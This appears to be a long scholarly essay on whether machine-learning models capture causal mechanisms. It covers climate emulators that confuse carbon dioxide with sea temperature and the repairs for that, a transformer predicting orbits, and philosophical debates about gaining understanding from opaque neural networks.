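Climate scientists use standard experiments to separate the effect of warm seas from that of carbon dioxide. One raises the sea surface temperature by 4 K everywhere and leaves carbon dioxide unchanged. In this experiment, SHiELD warms over both land and sea, while ACE2-SHiELD warms the air over the sea only slightly and cools the land.

The other experiment quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly. SHiELD's lower atmosphere then warmed slowly, because the ocean beneath it had to warm first. ACE2-SOM's atmosphere began shifting almost at once to the climate that SHiELD reached only after its ocean had warmed. The lower atmosphere completed the change in about 90 days and the stratosphere in less than 15, with energy that had no physical source. Rainfall dropped by almost a millimetre a day, roughly ten times the drop in SHiELD. Some drop was correct, but ACE2-SOM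 produced it for the wrong reason. The water content of its air had risen sharply while evaporation had barely increased, so the correction that balances the water budget cut the rainfall.

Both failures have the same cause. In the training records, high carbon dioxide always came with warm seas, just as X and Z rose together in the example of the rival laws. The network could therefore use carbon dioxide as a stand-in for sea temperature, and tests on years left out of training could not reveal this. ACE simulated too little warming when the seas warmed without a rise in carbon dioxide, and too much when carbon dioxide jumped without the seas warming.

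ACE receives both inputs, but it lacked examples in which they diverged. Kraus (2026), in *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, describes the same difficulty in engineering. Materials such as timber and concrete are often tested in climates where warm air is also dry, so a model can attribute a loss of stiffness to temperature when moisture caused it. In a simulation of this problem, the correlation between temperature and moisture was −0.998. Models fitted to those data were off by 3.6 per cent in a climate within their training range, but by 16.9 per cent on average, and up to 41.5 per cent, in a hot and humid one. Models fitted to data from a simulated chamber, where the experimenter set temperature and moisture separately, stayed within 3.2 per cent.

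### Varying the inputs independently

Clark and colleagues built the equivalent of that chamber inside SHiELD. They ran the model nine more times, for five years each, with sea surfaces that warmed by 1 K a year. Every 30 days they set carbon dioxide to a new value:

X = 2ⁿX₀

Here n is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 concentration. Carbon dioxide could therefore be anywhere between about 90 and 5,800 parts per million, whatever the sea temperature. They used powers of two because each doubling has roughly the same effect on the Earth's energy balance, and they waited 30 days between changes to let the stratosphere more or less settle. These changes meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention far better than industrial history does, because a random number determined the carbon dioxide and no other input depended on it.

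To find out which ingredient mattered, they trained networks with and without these random runs, and with and without a constraint that balances the global energy budget. They trained each of the four combinations twice, from different random starting points. Every network received 90 years of data, so the amount of data could not explain any difference. The networks without random runs got 45 years each of historical simulations and settled climates, while the others got 30 years each of historical simulations, settled climates and random runs.

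| Experiment | Earlier ACE | New ACE without random runs | New ACE with random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed seas, carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level | Warms by only about 0.3 K in 40 years | Close to SHiELD near the ground, stratosphere too cold | Close to SHiELD |
| Seas 4 K warmer | Land cools | Better, but still inaccurate | Typical error of 0.22 K |
| Carbon dioxide quadrupled, first 90 days | Jumps to the hotter climate | Jumps more slowly, but still too fast | Close to SHiELD |
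| Carbon dioxide quadrupled, ten years | Adjusts too fast | Fails to reach the right climate | Close to SHiELD |

The energy constraint slowed the false jump after a quadrupling but did not eliminate it. The constraint adds the same correction to the temperature everywhere, and this makes a wrong response conserve energy but does not fix it. Training on the random runs helped much more than adding the constraint, and networks trained on those runs roughly conserved energy even without it.

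The best network also reproduced an effect on clouds, although ACE has no variable for clouds. In SHiELD, a sudden rise in carbon dioxide reduces cloud within days, especially off the west coasts of Africa, the Americas and Australia, and the planet reflects less sunlight. The network predicted the right change in reflected sunlight in the right places.

In a much longer test, Clark and colleagues ran the network for 1,000 years at each of four fixed levels of carbon dioxide. Three of the runs were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, with nothing changing outside the model, almost all the water in the stratosphere disappeared within a year, and the planet then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years. They do not know why, although their tests suggest that neither the random runs nor the energy constraint was the main cause. If a physics-based model did this, a modeller could at least go through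 its equations and switch processes off one by one.

### Supplying the first step of the mechanism

The method of Yao and colleagues, called ReRoute, needs no new experiments for training. Physicists cannot follow everything that extra carbon dioxide does to the climate, but they know how it starts, by changing how much infrared radiation each layer of air absorbs and emits. ReRoute supplies this first step and leaves the rest to the network:

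next state = G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s)

In this equation, x is the current state of the atmosphere, s is the carbon dioxide concentration, and z stands for the other conditions, including sea temperature. G is the trained network, which now receives a reference concentration, s₀, whatever the real concentration is. Γ is the direct effect of changing the carbon dioxide concentration from s₀ to s, and it is zero when s equals s₀.

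To calculate Γ, the researchers ran a standard radiation program on a fixed average atmosphere at different carbon dioxide concentrations. They stored the change in heating for each layer and scaled it by ln(s/s₀), so that quadrupling carbon dioxide has exactly twice the direct effect of doubling it. Then they trained G a little further on its original data. G could no longer use carbon dioxide to fit the warmth of recent decades, so it used the sea surface instead. This extra training took less than a day on two graphics processors, about an eighteenth of the computing needed to train the network with the random runs.

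Yao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, this method recovers P(X | do(S = s′)), the distribution of climates that would follow if somebody set carbon dioxide to s′. There are four main assumptions:

- Γ is correct and covers everything on which carbon dioxide acts directly.
- A given change in carbon dioxide has the same direct effect whatever the state of the atmosphere.
- Carbon dioxide varies independently of the other disturbances that affect the climate.
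- The responses to the concentrations in the record determine the response to s′.

If Γ is correct and does not depend on the state of the atmosphere, then setting carbon dioxide to s′ affects the rest of the climate only by adding the known push Γ(s₀, s′). If carbon dioxide also varies independently of other disturbances, we can learn from the record how the climate responds to each push that has occurred. The last assumption lets us extend this to pushes that have not occurred. The researchers verified the core of the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

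The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it is not clear that the real climate satisfies them. Methane and aerosols changed along with carbon dioxide during the twentieth century, and ACE receives neither as an input, so the historical record probably violates the independence assumption. The direct effect of carbon dioxide also depends somewhat on the clouds and water vapour already in the air. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that observations alone cannot verify the final assumption for concentrations outside the range of the record. At those concentrations, a user of the model is in the same position as the operator of the sealed box at an untried setting.

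The researchers first tried ReRoute on a simple simulated system in which a current carries a substance while diffusion spreads it out. The speed of the current and the rate of diffusion had a correlation of 0.989 in training. When the researchers varied them separately, ReRoute reduced the average error after 100 steps by almost 90 per cent, from 0.0784 to 0.0082. But they knew the exact equations for this system and could put the full effect of both inputs into Γ, so the network had little left to get wrong.

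The climate tests are more informative. They started from the version of ACE that Clark and colleagues had trained without random runs, and measured the average error over all 51 outputs in standardised units:

| Experiment | Error without ReRoute | Error with ReRoute |
|---|---|---|
| Observed seas and carbon dioxide, 2012–2020 | 0.0359 | 0.0327 |
| Observed seas, carbon dioxide held fixed | 0.0311 | 0.0330 |
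| Carbon dioxide quadrupled | 0.1619 | 0.1324 |
| Carbon dioxide varied at random | 0.1135 | 0.0775 |

ReRoute helped most where carbon dioxide and the sea were furthest out of step. It cut the error by 18 per cent after carbon dioxide quadrupled and by about 32 per cent in the random runs. Most of the error remained, though some of it is ordinary weather, which no emulator could match day by day. The researchers did not compare ReRoute's errors with those of the network trained on the random runs, so it's unclear from these figures which repair is more accurate.

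They also applied ReRoute to ACE2-ERA5 and simulated 1940 to 2020 with the observed seas and ice but with carbon dioxide held at its 1940 level. The original version lost much of the surface warming, while the repaired one kept most of it. Nobody has observed such a world, so they treat this as a qualitative test. ReRoute was unlikely to fail it, because G always received the same concentration and carbon dioxide could affect the result only through the modest heating in Γ. The repair did improve observational prediction, lowering the simulated number of tropical cyclones for 2001–2010 from 49.8 a year to 43.6, against 40.3 in ERA5.

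Interventional data and knowledge of the mechanism can therefore partly substitute for each other. The random runs required a model on which researchers could experiment freely, and they gave no insight into the network. ReRoute can work with records of the real climate, but only for an input whose first effect researchers already know. A defender of functional grounding could say that the network trained on the random runs now predicts interventions correctly, which is all the standard requires. But it could do without the mechanism only because its training examples came from SHiELD, a model that includes the physics of radiation.

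Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), who include several of ACE's developers, similarly argue in their review *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that AI shifts the need for physics-based models instead of removing it. They propose two minimum requirements for AI in climate modelling. Users must be able to vary each outside influence, such as a greenhouse gas, independently of the others, and developers must test the model in conditions unlike those it was trained on. The early versions of ACE accepted any combination of inputs, but their answers were reliable only for combinations like those in the record.

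### What an emulator can learn from ordinary weather

Some effects of carbon dioxide happen so quickly that the processes behind them already operate in today's weather. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied one such effect, a reduction in rain, in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*. Extra carbon dioxide makes the lower atmosphere lose heat more slowly. Condensing water vapour normally replaces much of the lost heat, so less vapour condenses and less rain falls. This happens within about ten days, whereas the sea surface warms by only about 0.1 °C in the first month.

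The researchers used a version of ACE that was trained on about 40 years of simulated weather under 2010 conditions and does not take carbon dioxide as an input. At every step, a radiation program calculated how much changing carbon dioxide from its 2010 level would heat or cool each layer of the atmosphere, and the researchers added the result to ACE's temperatures. In the lower atmosphere, this changed temperatures by about 0.1 K a day, much less than weather does. They ran 96 one-month simulations for each of several concentrations, from half to eight times the 2010 level.

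The standard ACE got the direction wrong. Its rainfall increased with carbon dioxide while its evaporation decreased, so the model was creating water. The researchers suspect that the network had learned a misleading geographic pattern, because the warm tropics are also the rainiest places. They then redesigned ACE to calculate rainfall in each cell from the air above that cell and its immediate neighbours, instead of from the whole globe. With the same training data, the new design got both the direction and the size of the global change right. It matched regional changes less closely, especially over land.

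They also compared ACE with a hand calculation. If something heats the lower atmosphere by 1 K a day and cools the stratosphere by the same amount, the net heating is about 84 watts per square metre. With the surface temperature fixed, the air can stay in balance only by taking up that much less heat from the surface, and water vapour accounts for about 81 per cent of the reduction. A kilogram of vapour releases about 2.26 million joules when it condenses, so rainfall should drop by 2.6 millimetres a day, or by 2.3 if all the water also froze. The new design gave a result in this range, unlike the standard one.

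This is good evidence that a network can learn a correct response to conditions outside its training data, provided that the data contain each part of the response. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had fixed the design in advance. They chose it partly by checking how well it handled a quadrupling in two simulated years, although they did not use the other concentrations for this. Both designs could simulate the 2010 climate for years, so neither the training data nor skill at reproducing that climate determined whether rain would increase or decrease.

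In *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, Falasca (2026) argues that this is a general problem. An emulator may reproduce the averages and variability of an undisturbed climate but respond wrongly when that climate is disturbed. In one of his examples, Van Loon and colleagues warmed the sea one region at a time in ACE2-ERA5 and found that the effect on the planet's energy balance did not match the known relation. Using a simple mathematical model of the climate, Falasca found that a network could learn the correct responses when it had a very long record of every variable. When some variables were missing, as they always are for the real climate, success depended on choosing the right variables to model and on how the network represented the rest.

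### Faithful to a model or to the Earth?

Every quantitative success in the experiments with altered carbon dioxide was a match with another model. SHiELD served as the reference for ACE's response to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and Mahesh and colleagues compared their emulator with the physics-based model that had generated its training data. Such tests are very useful because researchers can run the reference model under any conditions they like, but the answer they treat as correct is only what that model would do.

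The reference model may be wrong about the Earth. The three versions of CM3 disagreed about whether the planet had warmed in the twentieth century, yet an emulator could match any one of them perfectly. SHiELD's energy budget does not quite balance. Its atmosphere gains about 1.13 watts per square metre that no known process accounts for, nearly a third of the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. Clark and colleagues deliberately include this unexplained heating in their energy constraint, which is correct because their aim is to reproduce SHiELD.

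Trusting ACE about the future therefore requires accepting that ACE behaves like SHiELD and that SHiELD behaves like the Earth. Researchers can gather as much evidence as they want for the first claim by running experiments on SHiELD, but the second has to rest on the same mixture of physics, tuning and past performance as for any other climate model. ACE is faster than SHiELD and can fail in new ways, but it provides no new evidence about the Earth.

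Training on reconstructed observations avoids the errors of a single climate model but makes the response to carbon dioxide harder to check. No one can change the real concentration at random every 30 days, so Clark and colleagues' remedy is unavailable for ACE2-ERA5, as they acknowledge. Mahesh and colleagues propose that any emulator design should pass tests against a physics-based model before anyone trains it on observations and uses it to study climate change. This is a sensible minimum, because a design that gets the direction of the rainfall change wrong in a simulated world shouldn't be trusted in the real one. But passing shows only that the design can learn the right response from simulated data, which may differ from the Earth's record in ways that affect what the emulator learns.

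### Did a network that predicts orbits learn Newton's law?

It is hard to say what an emulator of the atmosphere would have to contain in order to have learned the mechanism. Planetary orbits are a cleaner case, because the mechanism fits in one line. Two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, attract each other with the force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated planets moving under this law and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict their next positions. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error at all.

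Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet. If it had been using something like Newton's law to predict the orbits, it should have learned this task easily, but its force predictions were poor. To find out what law the predicted forces followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Some did not include the distance between the bodies. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the true masses and positions. The researchers concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that predicted orbits but did not carry over to other problems in the same physics.

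The result is strong evidence against one interpretation of the network's success, but others remain possible. Planets orbit stars in ellipses, and Kepler could predict planets' positions using ellipses decades before Newton explained why orbits have that shape. A network might likewise have learned a correct and general rule about ellipses that is of little use for calculating forces. The test also measures what a network learns easily from a little extra training, which is only indirect evidence about how it predicted orbits before that training.

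In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that the failure depended on how the network was built. Vafa's transformer chose each coordinate from a list of separate values, as a language model chooses words. When Liu's group had a transformer predict continuous coordinates and added noise to its training data, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, they found quantities inside it that corresponded to Newton's forces. Mahesh and colleagues had fixed ACE's rainfall predictions in a similar way, by restricting the network to nearby air. Both groups took the restriction from physics, where what happens next in a place depends on present conditions nearby.

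All these networks could predict undisturbed orbits, but their predictions should differ if something disturbed a planet's motion. Suppose a passing object gives a planet a sudden push. A network that fits an ellipse to a long series of past positions will make errors at first, because most of those positions lie on the old orbit. If the network instead works from the planet's latest position and velocity, it can predict the new orbit almost at once.

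## Can scientists understand the world through a model they do not understand?

An astronomer could use a neural network to predict where Mars will be next month without knowing whether the network relies on ellipses, forces or neither. Although the astronomer doesn't understand the network, using it might still help them understand something about Mars. Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee understanding the world, since a programmer may know every line of a simulation that resembles nothing real. Philosophers disagree about how well scientists must understand a model before it can help them understand anything else.

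### Sullivan's argument

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can gain understanding from a deep neural network (one with many layers between input and output) even if they cannot follow how it reaches its results. She starts with a simpler example, the calculation of a factorial. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. One program may keep a running total as it multiplies, while another sets up the whole chain and multiplies at the end. Both give the same answer, so a climate scientist whose model needs factorials does not need to know which program it uses to understand the climate.

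Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. A coin stays if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. After several rounds the coins form separate clusters, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. People can run the model by hand or in any programming language, and can see how mild preferences could divide a town without following any particular coin.

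This is only a how-possibly explanation. To explain why a real town is segregated, researchers also need evidence that its residents move for such reasons. According to Sullivan, nobody had that evidence when Schelling introduced the model, and the geographer William Clark supplied some of it in the early 1990s. The model then explained more than before, although nobody had learned more about how it worked. Clark's research reduced what Sullivan calls *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. In her view, link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding the world through deep networks.

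Sullivan accepts that a complete black box gives little understanding. Someone who knew only that a program turns mixed boards into divided ones could not use it to explain segregation. But she denies that deep networks are complete black boxes. Their developers choose the architecture and training procedure and test the result on new data. They can also use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, to check roughly what a network responds to. This might reveal that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

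### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan tests her claim on three networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a lot about what melanoma looks like, so link uncertainty is low, and she thinks the network can help doctors and patients understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its developers trained it mostly on white skin, which makes it unreliable for other patients, but she treats this as a limit on which patients it works for.

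Deep Patient, a neural network from Mount Sinai in New York, predicts illnesses from medical records. Its developers trained it on the records of about 700,000 patients and evaluated its predictions of 78 conditions in 76,214 people. It was more accurate than rival models, even for schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers suspected that because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, a record of the test does little to identify who will develop it. If so, the network's predictions depended partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which can help predict a diagnosis without explaining the illness.

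Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained another network on photographs from dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified the gay man 91 per cent of the time. For women, its accuracy was 83 per cent. They took this as support for the theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and poses, which prenatal hormones do not explain. Sullivan concludes that the network cannot help anyone understand the origins of sexual orientation, because the evidence linking it to those origins is missing.

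The three cases are good evidence that link uncertainty limits understanding. But as the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart point out in a reply to Sullivan, this does not show that opacity is harmless. Her comparison keeps opacity constant, so it cannot show whether opacity matters.

The melanoma network may also explain little. Dermatologists could say why an irregular mole needs a biopsy before anyone built the network, which adds only a classification of each photograph. Sullivan considers the objection that the outside evidence might provide all the explanation. She replies that Schelling's model still explains segregation after researchers have found the evidence for it. That is true, but Schelling's model describes a mechanism that the evidence can confirm, and the melanoma network gives its users no such description.

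### Is a neural network like a factorial?

Räz and Beisbart also reject the analogy with factorials. Anyone who knows the rule for factorials can work out the right answer for any number, whatever program computes it, but nobody has a comparable rule for recognising a handwritten 7. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶, and the developers of a digit-reading network know the right answers only for the tens of thousands of images in their collection. Schelling's model is a poor analogy for the same reason. Schelling chose its rules and could state them in a sentence, whereas nobody can state the rules a network acquires in training.

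Saliency maps help less than Sullivan suggests. Each map concerns a single image, and a slightly different image may produce a very different map. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's internal numbers and found that some widely used methods still produced similar maps, so those maps could not have been revealing what the network had learned.

Räz and Beisbart are most concerned that nobody fully understands why deep networks succeed on new data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels in standard collections of images, so that a picture of a dog might have the label "aeroplane", and trained networks on them. The networks learned the meaningless labels, which they could do only by memorising them. Such networks could memorise the real labels too, yet when trained on real labels they do well on new images. Researchers have since made progress on this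 puzzle, but Räz and Beisbart found no agreed solution.

Until there is one, they argue, scientists often cannot rule out that a network succeeds because of accidental features of its data, and citing such features explains nothing. They allow that networks can suggest hypotheses and reveal correlations, both of which may improve our grasp of a subject. But they object to the stronger claim that scientists can learn from an opaque network why something happens.

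### The asthma patients

A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows what can go wrong. It was very accurate, but it classed patients who also had asthma as low-risk. In the hospital records these patients really did die less often, because doctors gave them more intensive treatment. The network had correctly estimated

P(death | asthma)

under the usual care. Doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know

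P(death | asthma, do(send home))

which is likely to be much higher. The network was good at observational prediction, and the hospital wanted to use it for an interventional one.

In another reply to Sullivan, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech divide link uncertainty into two kinds. There may be too little evidence connecting a model to the world, or the data may represent something other than what the researchers want to study. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan largely welcomes this distinction and uses it to explain what went wrong with the pneumonia network. The association between asthma and survival was real, but it reflected the care hospitals give asthmatics, while the researchers wanted to know how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatics.

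Tamir and Shech also propose that networks help us understand only the relationships among features in the data. They think it is a mistake to expect a network to explain why a feature predicts an outcome. Sullivan replies that this treats the model as the thing to be understood, when scientists are using it to study something else. With Insa Lawler, she distinguishes explanations that a model contains from explanations that it induces, which scientists reach by combining the model's results with outside evidence. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Sullivan agrees that most networks offer only how-possibly explanations by themselves and that further research has to establish the causes.

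Researchers discovered the asthma problem because they had also trained a simpler model on the same records, and it contained a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. They inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, feared that it had learned others they could not see, and decided not to use it on patients. Räz and Beisbart hold that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model are not independent, and this case supports them, because the researchers found the faulty link by finding out what a model had learned. Sullivan can answer that comparing one model with another is an external check, which required no knowledge of the network's internal numbers. That is true, but the check worked only because the researchers could read the simpler model.

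### How a network learns and what it learns

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes between not knowing how a network learned and not knowing what it learned. He agrees with Sullivan that being unable to follow how training adjusted the network's internal numbers is often harmless, as it is in ordinary computer simulations. He considers it more serious not to know which features of the data the network relies on, because those features are the best clue to the mechanism that produced the data.

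Researchers can find out what information a network uses without studying how training led it to use that information. In a 2018 particle physics study, Spencer Chang and colleagues trained networks to recognise simulated collisions that had produced a hypothetical particle. They then reweighted the data so that a chosen physical quantity no longer helped to identify those collisions, and measured how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, removing the information about its mass reduced the networks to guessing. For another, the networks still did better than chance until the physicists also removed information about the directions in which the particle's products flew off.

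But they knew which quantities to remove, because they had simulated the collisions themselves. Boge worries about exploratory research, in which nobody knows what to look for. A network that searches for anomalies might pick out a group of collisions because of some feature that physicists have no concept for. New concepts can take a long time to develop. Michael Faraday introduced lines of magnetic force to make sense of his experiments, and the idea took about two decades to work out fully. Boge therefore expects deep learning to produce discoveries that scientists will struggle to explain. This is a forecast, based on how such networks work and on tests with data that physicists already understood.

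### What does understanding require?

Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what it is to understand why something happens. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, tries to avoid choosing between them by collecting conditions that most theories share. To understand why something happened, people must meet four conditions:

- They have an explanation of it that leaves out irrelevant information.
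- The explanation is true, or at least fits the central facts.
- They accept the explanation and can reason with it.
- They have good grounds for accepting it.

He applies these conditions to scientists who use a network to predict something but know little about how the network works. His example is a weather model that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues published in 2021. They trained 32 networks with almost no meteorology built in, and the combined forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading physics-based model. Later networks have done better than such models. A network that correctly predicts a thunderstorm can give the forecaster an understanding of the storm only if the network contains an explanation. The forecaster usually doesn't know whether it does, and people cannot accept an explanation or reason with it if they don't know they have it.

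Rival theories would support a similar verdict on this forecaster for different reasons. Henk de Regt holds that people understand a phenomenon if they can explain it consistently, in a way that fits the data, using a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to people who can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. A meteorologist who thinks in terms of warm, moist air rising can say straight away that drier air would make a storm less likely, while the forecaster with the network has to change the input and run the network again.

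Michael Strevens takes the strictest position, arguing in 2013 that people understand a phenomenon scientifically only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. On this view, accurate predictions contribute to understanding only if they lead someone to such an explanation. Kareem Khalifa also ties understanding to correct explanations but allows for degrees. On his account, people understand why something happened better the closer they come to knowing the explanation. A forecaster would make some progress by varying the humidity values given to the network and then confirming from weather records that humidity makes the difference, but not just by producing correct forecasts.

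Catherine Elgin's theory looks the most favourable to black boxes because she allows useful falsehoods. The ideal gas model, for example, assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the fiction helps people understand how real gases behave. For Elgin, a network therefore need not match the atmosphere part by part. But she also requires people to grasp a comprehensive body of information, based on fact, that they can use to draw conclusions and construct arguments. The ideal gas meets this requirement because its falsehoods are simple enough to reason with, while the numbers inside a network are too complex for that, whether or not they correspond to anything in the atmosphere.

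All these theories allow a scientist to start from an opaque network and reach understanding through other evidence, which is what Sullivan and Lawler mean by an induced explanation. Beisbart says his argument is compatible with this. He denies only that a correct prediction from a network whose workings no one understands is enough for understanding.

Even if the network understood the weather, the forecaster would not gain that understanding by reading its output, just as a patient does not gain a doctor's understanding by reading a prescription. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a deliberately undemanding standard that machines could meet. A system understands some property of its subject if it contains an adequate internal model of real regularities, if stable principles connect that model to the subject, and if the model supports reliable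 predictions. Even this standard requires more than accuracy, since a system that had only memorised the right answers would fail it. Freeborn argues that deep networks often meet the standard, although their understanding is "fractured" into pieces that work locally and rarely combine into general principles.

### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists face a trade-off, because their most accurate models are the ones that give them the least understanding. One of her examples is the problem of working out how an arm will move from the activity of neurons in the brain's motor cortex. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues did this with a simple sum:

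predicted direction = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + r₃d₃ + …

Each neuron has a preferred direction, d, for which it fires most, and r is how far its current firing exceeds its average. A neuroscientist can tell from the formula that when neurons preferring leftward movement fire more, the prediction will shift to the left. The 2012 neural network by David Sussillo and colleagues is more accurate, but nobody can work out its behaviour this way. Chirimuuta adds that writing down the network's equations would not help much, because they contain too many terms and are not simple sums.

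Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that accurate models are often harder to understand. They object that Chirimuuta confuses how easily people can understand a model with how much it can help them understand the brain. They imagine two researchers, Alice and Bob, studying a behaviour that depends on five factors. Suppose, to put numbers on the example, that the true rule is

y = 0.8a + 0.9b + 0.7c + 0.2d + 0.1e

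Bob's model is a + b, which he understands perfectly. Alice's model is the true rule, but she always forgets the last term. When every factor is 10, the correct value is 27. Bob predicts 20 and Alice predicts 26. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better, even though she only partly understands her model.

The example shows that a complicated model can be better than a simple one, but it doesn't show the same for an opaque model. Alice knows what her five factors are and roughly how much each contributes, which the user of a deep network does not. Accuracy is also the example's only measure of understanding, so by that measure somebody who copied Alice's answers would understand the behaviour as well as she does. In Crook and Kästner's full account, understanding also includes the ability to answer a wide range of questions about a phenomenon and the ability to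 control it, or at least to describe how one could.

Their case from real research is stronger. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues asked whether brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons help animals keep things in mind. They trained some networks with such changes and some without on a memory task. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with the changes held up better when they lost connections, and their activity was more like that of a monkey's prefrontal cortex. By changing the networks' design, the researchers learned what difference a particular mechanism could make, even though the trained networks were still hard to interpret. They then needed evidence from real brains to determine whether the mechanism operates there.

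Chirimuuta is therefore probably right about single models, and Crook and Kästner are probably right about neuroscience as a whole, because neuroscientists combine many models with experiments and other evidence. Crook and Kästner say it is an empirical question whether complex models will deepen our understanding. Their argument rules out a trade-off in principle, but a laboratory could still get ever better predictions from its networks and never do the extra work.

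### Trusting a black box

Many users of opaque models only need to know whether to believe the output. *Computational reliabilism*, a theory developed by Juan Durán and his co-authors, holds that researchers have good grounds for believing a computer's results if the process that produces them gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known answers, agreement with other methods, a record of past successes and the judgement of experts. Researchers don't have to follow the calculation, just as surgeons could justify using ether because it worked reliably, without knowing how it worked.

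This is a theory of justified belief, not of understanding. A forecaster with a reliable network has good grounds for believing that a storm is coming. But Beisbart's last condition requires good grounds for accepting an explanation, and a record of accurate forecasts does not provide an explanation. A model is also reliable only within a certain range of circumstances, as the failures of the early versions of ACE showed.

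*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) applies similar ideas to astronomy, beginning with an easy case. Volunteers had found 1,488 asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. Researchers trained a classifier on the volunteers' results and ran it on the whole archive, where it marked 2,487 more possible trails. Experts examined these and confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to know how the classifier worked, but they did need the experts, who left almost a third of the candidates unconfirmed.

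Black holes are a harder case because astronomers cannot check a picture against the real thing. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world so that they act like a single dish as wide as the Earth, but with most of its surface missing. Many images fit the data equally well, so astronomers need algorithms with built-in assumptions to choose one. They used several algorithms with different assumptions and trusted only the features that the results shared. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, nearly all the methods and settings favoured a ring. The astronomers dismissed the bright spots on the ring as artefacts because the spots moved when the method changed.

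Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could use opaque machine-learning methods alongside these algorithms and hold them to the same standards. In their view, astronomers should trust such a method where they can test it against accepted results or where independent methods agree with it. Where those checks exist, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the method explainable.

They reach a different conclusion about the simulations that astronomers use to interpret the images. Modellers build these from the physics of gravity, magnetism and hot gas, without machine learning, and compare them with 11 facts about Sagittarius A*. None of the standard simulations matched all 11, although two matched nine if the astronomers ignored the tests of how the source varies over time. Six less conventional simulations seemed to pass every test until the astronomers ran them longer, when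 each failed at least one. The fault could lie in missing physics, a wrong measurement or a numerical error, and nobody can tell which. Lenhard and Winsberg described the same difficulty in climate models.

Doboszewski and Elder count these simulations as opaque and think that astronomers do need to understand how they work, since their purpose is to reveal what the gas is doing. On their view, opacity does not require machine learning, because the modellers wrote every equation themselves. A more transparent algorithm can also inherit problems from such simulations. PRIMO, a machine-learning method that produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 about twice as sharp as the original, does not use a deep network and is fairly transparent. But it learned what black holes look like from simulations of this type. These simulations fit M87 much better than they fit Sagittarius A*, so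 an image of Sagittarius A* made in the same way might reproduce their mistakes.

Astronomers therefore have good reason to believe there is a ring around Sagittarius A*. They do not yet understand why the real gas flickers less than the gas in most simulations, and a more reliable imaging algorithm would not provide an explanation.

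## If an AI's explanation predicts correctly, is it grounded?

Unlike a weather network, which gives a forecast without reasons, a language model will produce an explanation for almost anything it recommends, but the explanation may be fluent and still wrong. To test this, Chacón Sartori had a language model speed up programs and tune a neural network, then compared its stated reasons with measurements. Other researchers have tested language models' explanations of their own answers, mostly by checking whether the explanations help a reader predict the model's next answer.

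### Speeding up programs and tuning a network

In each round of the experiments, the language model received measurements, generated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, selected one change from a fixed list and then received the result. Chacón Sartori ran the experiments in late December 2025 and January 2026, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check.

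One task was compiler optimisation. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a processor, and some translations run faster than others. The model had ten rounds on each of ten small numerical programs and could choose from 12 changes, such as "vectorising" a loop so that the processor handled several numbers at once. Its measurements were the number of instructions completed per clock cycle, how often the processor mispredicted which way the program would branch, and the cache-miss rate, which is how often the data the processor needs are missing from a small, fast store close to it. The measurements left out much else that affects speed, such as how well the processor fetches data in advance.

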